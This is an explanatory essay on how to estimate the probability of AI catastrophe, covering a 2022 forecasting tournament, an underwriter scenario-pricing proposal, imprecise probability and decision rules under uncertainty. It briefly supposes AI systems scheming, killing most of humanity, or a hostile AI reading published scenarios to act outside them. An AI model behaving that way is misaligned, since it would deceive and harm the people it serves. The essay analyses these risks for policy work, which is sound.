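A forecasting tournament rewards accurate predictions, which is hard to do when the answer will arrive in 2100 or never. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and there are few good early signs of long-run outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around these problems later that year in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects.

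They worked from June to October, first alone and then in teams that discussed one another's reasons. Nobody could settle the questions yet, so the institute also had participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say and rewarded those who came closest, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. It also gave prizes for good written explanations. These were the median answers about AI.

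| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both questions are about deaths, so a takeover that left most people alive would not count. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high, although both groups' medians are tiny. The groups disagreed less about other dangers, and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers depended partly on how fragile they thought the world was in general, not only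 on what they knew about AI.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. With this assumption, the median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the AI experts. If we treat extinction as impossible without AGI, dividing the first figure by the second shows roughly how likely each group thought AGI was to arrive in time. The result is 22 per cent for the superforecasters and 33 per cent for the experts, though medians don't combine exactly like this. The two groups therefore differed by a factor of about 1.5 on the chance that AGI would arrive in time, and by a factor of six on the risk of extinction if it did.

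In their written arguments, doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to spend resources finding them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to avoid giving AI control of critical systems. Others answered that companies and governments would hand over control because it was efficient, that AI might invent weapons nobody had thought of, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

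The participants best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24 per cent. If people who understand others' views are also better judges of the future, the true risk may be lower than either group's overall median. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. And superforecasters did better on this measure mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom have spent years talking to each other about forecasting.

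The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to think about catastrophe. The institute also gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent. Nobody knows how much this pulled people's answers towards that figure.

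### Why nobody changed their mind

Participants argued for four months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. If two people respect each other's judgement and want only to be right, learning that they disagree should bring their estimates closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants instead looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would ever embarrass them. They pointed out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

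There may also be more mundane reasons. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled that replies often took more than a week. One had forgotten what he had been thinking by the time he got a reply, and another wished that people could have talked on calls instead of through written comments. Some lost interest because the process was so slow.

A later project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, removed some of these obstacles by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Better discussion did not bring the groups to agreement, and their estimates now differed by a factor of about 170.

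But when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, the two groups nearly agreed. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. So most of the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, but they seem to have doubted that anything so drastic could happen this century. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about speed and the worst outcomes than about whether AI is dangerous.

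The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they record opinion at that time. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate on these overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI models had improved faster than participants expected, and that the superforecasters had underestimated this progress most.

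This is a reason for sceptics to raise their estimates, though perhaps not by much. The superforecasters' answers imply that if they became certain that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225 to 1 per cent. To reach the experts' figures, they would also have to change their minds about what such AI would do, and scores on mathematics and reading tests are poor evidence about that.

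### Asking underwriters to price a story

Forecasters can only estimate dangers that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) proposed a regular process for thinking of more. One team would write detailed accounts of AI catastrophes that haven't happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do. The writers would publish the results and repeat the process with a new story for as long as it seemed worthwhile.

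The idea comes from an exercise in terrorism insurance. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one of these, a car bomb explodes in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and the wind carries radioactive caesium about ten kilometres across the city. Insurers have to work out what they would owe for damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers. They don't have to estimate how likely the attack is, so the underwriters in the new scheme would have a harder job.

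The researchers sketched an AI version in which a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. They want such stories to include points where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In this one, the company running the AI system might notice the request and warn the police. A story could be useful even if the underwriters' probability for it was wrong, because it might suggest a precaution that works in many similar cases.

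Analysts can then work out the expected yearly damage, as they did for cyberattacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that underwriters consider three scenarios. Each year, the first has a 1 in 100 chance of costing £2 billion, the second a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing £50 billion, and the third a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing £1,000 billion. Their expected yearly losses are £20 million, £50 million and £100 million, which add up to £170 million. The rarest event contributes the most. In the researchers' model, an analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a fraction of these risks. If the fraction is a quarter, she will estimate £42.5 million instead of £170 million.

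Carpenter and colleagues prove that speculation gives a better estimate in their model, but the proof assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses cancel out on average. If they do, adding more scenarios will obviously help. The whole method depends on underwriters being able to judge an unprecedented catastrophe without consistently guessing too high or too low, and the model doesn't address whether they can. They acknowledge that nobody sees the losses that would really have followed, so the estimates can't be checked against reality.

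A story that names the street corner and the hour is easier to price than "a terrorist attack", because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers. But the probability of exactly that attack at that hour is practically zero, and each extra detail lowers the probability even though it can make the story more convincing. Underwriters need to know how likely any attack of that general kind is, and somebody has to decide how broad the kind should be. If two stories describe overlapping kinds of attack, adding their expected losses counts some of the damage twice.

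Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should help with that last problem, because the underwriters can still put the chance of an alarming scenario close to zero. The researchers think this could calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. They also warn that writers may keep inventing variations on disasters they already know, and that one attack may make others more likely, which the researchers' simple model leaves out. An AI system with harmful goals might read the published scenarios and do something that wasn't in them, so the researchers suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

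Carpenter and colleagues note that companies have already begun to offer AI insurance. But the speculative exercise would ask underwriters only to estimate prices, not to sell policies at them. It would borrow the marine insurers' skill without the losses that penalised their bad estimates. Selling real policies would give insurers some of that incentive to be accurate about smaller accidents, which happen often enough to ruin an insurer that misjudges them. It would work less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. If a company with £10 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay £1,000 billion, the expected damage is £1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only £10 million. It could charge just over a hundredth of the price needed to cover the expected damage and still expect to make money.

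## Declining to give a single number

Some people think that anyone asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe should decline to give a number, just as an underwriter can decline to insure a risk they have no basis for pricing. In their view, the evidence doesn't support any particular number, and giving one anyway misleads whoever relies on it.

### Probabilities without numbers

The economist John Maynard Keynes doubted that underwriters' prices measured anything very exactly. He wrote in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that in August 1912 Lloyd's of London charged 60 per cent to insure against Woodrow Wilson becoming president of the United States, 30 per cent against William Taft and 20 per cent against Theodore Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110 per cent, and they rose or fell with the number of people who wanted each policy. After the steamship *Waratah* disappeared off South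 Africa, the rates for reinsuring it rose when unidentified wreckage was found and fell when people remembered a ship that had drifted for two months in similar circumstances without serious damage. Underwriters quoted 75, 83 and 78 per cent on different days, and Keynes thought the exact figures were largely a matter of caprice.

For Keynes, a probability was a relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, and evidence could strengthen a conclusion without strengthening it by any definite amount. A characteristic mark on a painting makes it more likely that a certain artist painted it, but we can't say it makes this twice as likely. Keynes compared probability to similarity. A boy may look more like his father than like his uncle, but it would be odd to say he looks twice as much like his father.

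Sometimes we can't even say which of two things is more likely. Keynes gave the example of going for a walk when the barometer is high, which suggests dry weather, but the clouds are black. He argued that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, because we have no way to weigh the barometer against the clouds. He thought it rational to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella, and "to waste no time on the debate". People who try to weigh an AI model's good behaviour in tests against an argument that it might be scheming are in much the same position.

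Keynes held that a probability is unknown to us only if we lack the skill to work it out from the evidence we already have. He thought it was usually a confusion to say that the probability of rain has a value we just don't know. If we look up the statistics on railway accidents before a journey, we learn how likely we are to die given those statistics. On his account, this doesn't tell us what the probability was for someone who hadn't seen them, because new evidence creates a new probability.

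Keynes also described an English court case of 1911 in which the judges needed a number whether or not the evidence supported one. A newspaper had held a beauty contest in which readers chose 50 finalists and Seymour Hicks was to pick 12 winners. One finalist did not get a fair opportunity to attend her appointment with him, and sued for the loss of her chance. That chance depended on Hicks's personal taste, and she had also come first in her district, which must have improved it by an amount nobody could state. One of the appeal judges put both facts aside and treated her as an average finalist, with about one chance in four. Keynes called this rough justice, reached by ignoring part of the evidence. The number was good enough for the court, which had to award her something, but it would have been a poor guide for someone betting on the contest.

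These examples show only that nobody has found a way to put a number on every probability, not that it can't be done. Keynes also noticed that we can often place a probability between two others that do have numbers. If someone is sure that an AI catastrophe by 2100 is more likely than getting 20 heads in a row but less likely than rolling a six, she has put its probability between about one in a million and one in six. That range is very wide, but it still rules out many estimates.

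### The weight of evidence

Keynes also called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. In Scott Alexander's example, the fair coin and the possibly biased coin have the same probability of landing heads, but the fair coin's probability has more weight. Keynes said, metaphorically, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference between them.

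New relevant evidence always adds weight, but it doesn't always make an estimate more definite. A forecaster might think the risk of an AI catastrophe is around 5 per cent, then learn that nearly all of that risk depends on whether one training method produces schemers. The risk is 30 per cent if it does and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. She now knows more, but she has to take a wider range of values seriously.

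Keynes thought that when we know little and could easily learn more, it is often best to do so before acting. But at some point further inquiry stops being worth the trouble, and he could find no principle for deciding when. He called this "a very confusing problem" and was not sure that the theory of weight had much practical use.

### Risk and uncertainty

Another economist, Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for situations where we know, from calculation or past records, how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations where we don't know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. A brewery that knows one bottle in 200 will burst faces a risk, but it faces uncertainty about whether people will buy a new drink unlike any other.

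An AI catastrophe clearly falls under what Knight called uncertainty, but his argument doesn't rule out using a probability for it. He wrote that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. The person deciding expresses her opinion as a number of successes in a given number of trials and treats it like any other probability. The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters mainly because people can deal with risks by grouping them. For example, an insurer of 10,000 houses can treat fires as a fairly steady yearly cost.

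Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any case as completely isolated, since gains and losses tend to cancel out over a lifetime. The only exception he allowed was a decision that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake. An existential catastrophe is that exception on the largest scale, because humanity would have no other cases in which to make up the loss. By Knight's reasoning, then, people who have to decide about it will act on an opinion much as they would on a measured probability. If they call the situation uncertain, they acknowledge that the opinion may be badly wrong, but they still have to use it.

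### A committee of probabilities

Modern defenders of ranges, such as the philosophers James Joyce and Isaac Levi, think that even a perfect reasoner may have no single probability to act on, because the evidence can be too unspecific to support one. The philosopher Adam Elga, who quotes both, rejects this view in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next item will be toothpaste? We have no statistics on such bags, and 18, 54 and 91 per cent all seem arbitrary. It is natural to give a range instead, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

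The theory of imprecise probability makes this idea exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a person's state of belief as a committee. Each member assigns a precise probability to every claim and follows the usual rules of probability. If every member thinks *A* is more likely than *B*, so does the person. If the members disagree, the person is undecided. Each member updates separately on new evidence.

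Boris and Clara responded correctly to the same evidence and still disagreed widely. If theirs were the lowest and highest estimates on a committee, its whole range would shift upwards without getting narrower. A committee that started with every value between 0 and 100 per cent would still have that full range after seeing strong evidence. Someone therefore has to exclude the most extreme members before looking at the evidence, which is still a choice of starting weights, though a less demanding one than choosing a single number.

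Many people seem to treat known and unknown odds differently. In a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Both fit if people give blue a range of probabilities, from 0 to 2/3, and prefer bets whose odds they know. Another explanation is that people suspect whoever is offering the bet of having rigged the urn. Some later experiments also found the pattern less common than researchers had thought.

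### Does a bet reveal a number?

The betting argument for precise probabilities depends on a person having one price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if there is an AI catastrophe by 2100, and that the money could be collected. Dora would buy the ticket for £2 or less and sell it for £20 or more. At £10, she would do neither. If her refusal to buy showed that she puts the probability below 10 per cent, her refusal to sell would equally show that she puts it above 10 per cent. It is more sensible to say that her probability is a range from 2 to 20 per cent.

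Critics can reply that in real life Dora often can't refuse both. A government either adopts a safeguard or doesn't, and its choice seems to show whether it considers the probability high enough to justify the safeguard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that someone who has to choose may be undecided between the options without thinking them equally good, and that we can tell the difference by improving one option slightly. If Dora thought that buying the ticket for £10 was exactly as good as not buying it, a penny discount would make her prefer to buy it, but if she is undecided, she will probably still be undecided at £9.99.

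Elga has a stronger objection, based on two bets about some proposition *H*. Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone with a precise probability for *H* will want bet A if that probability is below 60 per cent and bet B if it is above 40 per cent, so she will always want at least one of them. But someone who gives *H* a range of probabilities from 10 to 80 per cent has no clear reason to accept either. If she turns down first one and then the other, she misses out on a guaranteed $5, since accepting both would have won her $15 and lost her $10 whether or not *H* was true. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

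A government could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose one department declines to buy a safeguard for $10 billion because the risk may be too low to justify it. Another department runs a different safeguard that is equally effective, and refuses a company's offer of $15 billion for permission to drop it because the risk may be high. If the first department had bought its safeguard and the second had accepted the offer, the country would have had the same protection and $5 billion more.

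We could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were at the midpoint of the range. The midpoint of 10 to 80 per cent is 45 per cent, so we would value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45 per cent is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answered that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. This seems right at least when she knows about both bets in advance, as she does in Elga's example. She can see that the bets together are worth $5 whatever she thinks about *H*, and plan to accept both. The two departments would have to talk to each other to do this. One advantage of a shared number is that it would have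 kept their decisions consistent even if they never spoke.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't support any particular estimate of the risk from AI. He claims only that a perfectly rational person would have some precise probability, and leaves open whether two such people with the same evidence could have different ones.

### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more practical reason for rejecting estimates of AI extinction risk. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is an inductive estimate, which uses past cases, but they think no past case is similar enough. The second is a deductive estimate, which uses a trustworthy model of how something works. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, for example, Sherlock Holmes puts the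 chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands AI development that well. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than the physics behind asteroid forecasts, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such a system.

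That leaves subjective estimates, which they describe as guesses. In their view, a forecaster's judgement still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and the forecaster has only avoided explaining them. They read the reasons participants gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament and found the sort of speculation anyone might engage in. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They also argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions can't show whether she is good at estimating very small probabilities.

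The second half of the argument is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release AI models openly limits the freedom of everyone who would have used them, so it has to be able to explain to the public any forecaster's number it relies on. A person who offers odds on a horse race owes no such explanation, because nobody has to accept the odds.

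They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to events that can happen only once. They largely agree with Scott Alexander on this, and think better evidence could in theory make such estimates reliable one day. They also don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as academic work, and accept that companies might find the forecasts useful. In policy, they see a role for forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's effects on the economy.

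An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make these claims easier to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor say, for instance, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader could ask by how much. Forecasts can also show how opinion changes as news comes in. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. By 11 February 2022 they had raised this to 70 per cent, and Russia invaded 13 days later.

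The same reply used an example in which one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance, raises her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person had thought one 80 per cent likely, so his estimate rises only from 10 to 10.2 per cent. The sizes of these changes are supposed to show how differently the two people see the world.

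But the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of the cyberattack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe once it has happened give a risk of 1 in 100,000 from this route alone, which is ten times her original estimate for all routes together. The mistake supports both sides. We could not have found it if she had said "extremely unlikely" and then "very unlikely", so numbers do make beliefs easier to check. On the other hand, someone arguing for such numbers wrote down a set that could not all be right, which suggests that people don't have much feel for very small probabilities.

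A reader of the original essay raised a different problem. If estimates of the risk are unreliable, they can't show that the risk is low, so it is unclear how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that governments should not restrict AI development. They answer that the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This position is consistent and doesn't need a low estimate. But it is a rule for deciding who should prevail when the evidence is inconclusive, and people who think that everyone has a right to protection from reckless companies could put the burden on the developers instead. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so the burden of proof can't justify it. It needs the same kind of support that Narayanan and Kapoor ask of others.

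The argument from legitimacy is also much stronger against a ban on AI research than against a modest safety requirement. A very burdensome policy is justified only if the risk is fairly high, but even a small risk can justify a less burdensome policy. It therefore helps to work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a given policy before arguing about the exact probability.

### Deciding with a range

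Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and halves the chance of an AI catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe without the safeguard. The safeguard reduces the expected damage by half of *p* × $10 trillion, or *p* × $5 trillion. It is worth buying if this is more than $10 billion, so *p* has to be greater than

$10 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 0.2 per cent.

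If the evidence supports a range of 0.5 to 10 per cent, the expected saving is between $25 billion and $500 billion. The government should buy the safeguard, and doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 1 per cent or 8. In the tournament, for example, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was about seven times the superforecasters', but both were above 0.2 per cent.

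A range of 0.01 to 10 per cent is harder to act on, because it includes values on both sides of the break-even point. The expected saving is $0.5 billion at the bottom of the range and $500 billion at the top, so buying the safeguard could leave the government anywhere from $9.5 billion worse off to $490 billion better off on average. Whether it should buy depends on which decision rule it uses.

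| Rule | Buy at $10 billion? | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for the worst value in the range | Yes | $500 billion |
| Use the midpoint of the range | Yes | About $250 billion |
| Keep the largest possible regret small | Yes | About $250 billion |
| Act only if every value favours it | No | $0.5 billion |
| Allow anything that some value favours | Either | Anywhere from $0.5 billion to $500 billion |

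Under the worst-case rule, the government compares the options at 10 per cent. Without the safeguard, the expected damage is $1,000 billion. With it, the expected damage plus the price comes to $510 billion, so the government buys it. It would also have bought the safeguard at a price of $499 billion, even though the safeguard might be worth only $0.5 billion. In effect, whoever sets the top of the range makes the decision. If the loss is human extinction, and we count everyone who might otherwise have lived in the future, we would have to pay almost any price under this rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

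Following the worst-case rule can also mean doing nothing. Suppose the measure might backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, so that it could either halve *p* or increase it by half. With the measure, the worst case is then a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and an expected cost of $1,510 billion. Without it, the worst-case expected cost is still $1,000 billion, so someone following the rule would leave AI developers alone.

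The midpoint rule gives different answers on different scales. Halfway between 0.01 and 10 per cent is about 5 per cent, which makes the safeguard worth $250 billion. If we count in powers of ten, the midpoint is about 0.32 per cent and the safeguard is worth $16 billion. The government would buy it for $10 billion in either case, but at $20 billion its decision would depend on the scale.

Regret is the difference between the outcome of a decision and the outcome of the best decision. If the government buys, its regret is at most $9.5 billion, but if it doesn't, its regret could reach $490 billion. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret therefore favours buying. In a simple choice like this one, that rule always agrees with using the ordinary midpoint, so it shares the midpoint's weakness.

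Someone who insists that every value in the range must favour the safeguard will not buy it. This rule is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments should adopt policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Some policies meet that standard. Better computer security, for instance, also protects against ordinary criminals. But a safeguard whose only benefit was to prevent a catastrophe would never meet it, and refusing the safeguard costs $490 billion on average if the risk is 10 per cent. The result also depends on whether the safeguard is already in place. If it were, and we required every value to favour removing it, we would keep it.

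The last rule in the table permits any choice that some value in the range supports. It is the most faithful to the evidence but the least helpful to an official facing a deadline.

Learning more may be better than any of these. If the government could learn *p* at once from a $1 billion study, it would buy the safeguard only if it was worthwhile, and its regret would never exceed the price of the study. But suppose the study takes a year, and the risk is 10 per cent, spread evenly over ten years. Going without the safeguard during that year adds about half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, or $50 billion of expected damage. In that case, buying the safeguard first and studying the risk afterwards has a smaller maximum regret than waiting for the study. This doesn't solve Keynes's general problem of when to stop gathering evidence, but in a particular case we can at least compare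 the costs of a mistake and a delay.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that the European Commission has never specified a method for calculating it. A company that is unsure of a probability could use either end of its range. With a range of 0.01 to 10 per cent and a loss of $10 trillion, the expected damage is $1 billion at the lower end and $1 trillion at the upper end. Since the Act leaves much of the assessment to companies, Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation results in less regulation. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

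They also argue that under the Act, probability implicitly matters only once a possible harm is serious enough. The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban applies without anyone having to estimate the chance that a particular system will harm someone. Jackson and colleagues note that the international bans on chemical and biological weapons similarly treat some risks as intolerable, whatever their probability. Regulators could likewise require precautions against AI catastrophes without agreeing on a number. They would still need some way to set aside far-fetched dangers, since people can imagine a route to disaster for almost any technology.

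The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models more detailed guidance. Companies that sign it agree to model and estimate large-scale risks by "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues observe that the code doesn't define these methods and that nobody agrees on what they are. They say that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also calls for risk assessments but leaves the methods largely undefined.

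### What "low" means

Some developers describe the risk in words. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as "very low". In September it rated the risk as "low". If the company used the same scale for the same kind of harm both times, its assessment of the risk went up. Leibniz thought a good chess player could make this sort of judgement, about which of two things is greater but not by how much.

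The words don't commit Anthropic to a particular probability. "Very low" could mean 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent, and the safeguard in the example would be a waste of money at the first figure but well worth the money at the second. Readers also can't tell from the words why the rating changed. The company might have found new signs of danger or lost confidence in earlier evidence of safety. The difference matters because signs of danger might call for a change to the model, while weak evidence might only call for better tests.

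Readers also interpret such words differently. When 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases like "highly unlikely", their answers ranged widely. Numbers don't entirely prevent this problem. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, but because she had given a figure, it was clear what they disagreed about.

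It would also be very hard to show that a rating of "low" was wrong. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so even a catastrophe would not strictly contradict it, and a year without one would be no evidence that "low" was better than "very low" or "moderate". A company can make its ratings more informative by giving a range of probabilities for each word, along with the kind of harm and the period it covers. If it won't give numbers, it can still promise to delay the release of any model it rates "moderate". Outsiders would then know how the rating affected the company's decisions, and could see whether it kept its promise.

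## Whether estimates of small probabilities can be checked

One dry day doesn't prove a weather forecaster wrong for giving a 30 per cent chance of rain, but after she has given that forecast a thousand times, we can count the wet days. If there were about 300, those forecasts were well calibrated, which means that the stated probability matched how often it rained.

Much of the disagreement about AI depends on whether anyone can pass a similar test for events that happen at most once in a thousand tries. Anyone who could pass it would deserve some trust when judging rare disasters, even with no cases to count. The case for declining to give a number is stronger if nobody can.

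### Grading a forecast

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing about that day in particular. Researchers therefore use scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known and give better scores to forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

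The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, gave the example of a forecaster who sees a 60 per cent chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the Syrian presidency by a certain date. If he does, her score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and if he doesn't, it is 0.6², or 0.36.

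The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast that gives Assad a 60% chance of losing the presidency scores ln 0.6, or −0.51, if he loses it, and ln 0.4, or −0.92, if he keeps it. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

Under both rules, a forecaster can expect her best score if she reports what she really believes. Suppose she thinks the probability is *q* but says *p*. Her expected Brier score is

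*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

She can't do anything about *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only if she says *q*.

Comparing forecasts of 1 per cent and one in a million shows that the rules treat rare events very differently.

| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
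| One in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |

If the event doesn't happen, both forecasts get almost perfect scores under either rule. If it does happen, the Brier scores are still close, but the log score is three times as bad for the lower forecast. A forecaster who said zero would get an infinitely bad log score, which no later success could offset.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this heavy penalty pushes estimates of AI risk upwards. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 10 per cent gets her best expected score by reporting the mean, about 5 per cent. But she should also use the mean to decide on a bet, so in this case the scoring rule hasn't distorted her answer.

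### How many questions would it take?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more serious objection to relying on track records. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she says "1 per cent" whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They asked how many forecasts each would have to make for the perfect forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better average score.

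They calculated that detecting a habit of overestimating rare events would take around a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. They concluded that such a habit is "simply empirically undetectable".

In their argument, the cautious forecaster's floor, *e*, is 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below *e*, which make up a share *e* of the total. On each of those events, the perfect forecaster's expected advantage is roughly *e* with the log score and *e*² with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is roughly *e*² and *e*³. But luck makes individual scores vary much more than this, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. The average of *N* scores therefore has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*), which must be smaller than the advantage to be detected. That requires roughly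 1/*e*⁴ events, or a hundred million, for the log score, and 1/*e*⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

These figures are orders of magnitude because the calculation leaves out constant factors. Including them raises the requirement to about two billion forecasts for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score.

However, the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the variation in their scores comes from who happened to get more surprising outcomes. A tournament can remove this source of variation by giving everyone the same questions. The two forecasters agree on every event with a true probability of 1 per cent or more, so their scores on those events cancel out.

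We can redo the calculation for this case. Consider an event whose true probability *q* is below *e*. If it happens, the perfect forecaster's log score is worse than the cautious one's by ln(*e*/*q*). If it doesn't happen, the perfect forecaster's score is better by about *e* − *q*. The average advantage per question, over all values of *q* from 0 to 1, is

∫₀ᵉ [(*e* − *q*) − *q* ln(*e*/*q*)] d*q* = *e*²/2 − *e*²/4 = *e*²/4.

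Nearly all the variance comes from the rare occasions when the event happens, and is about

∫₀ᵉ *q* [ln(*e*/*q*)]² d*q* = *e*²/4.

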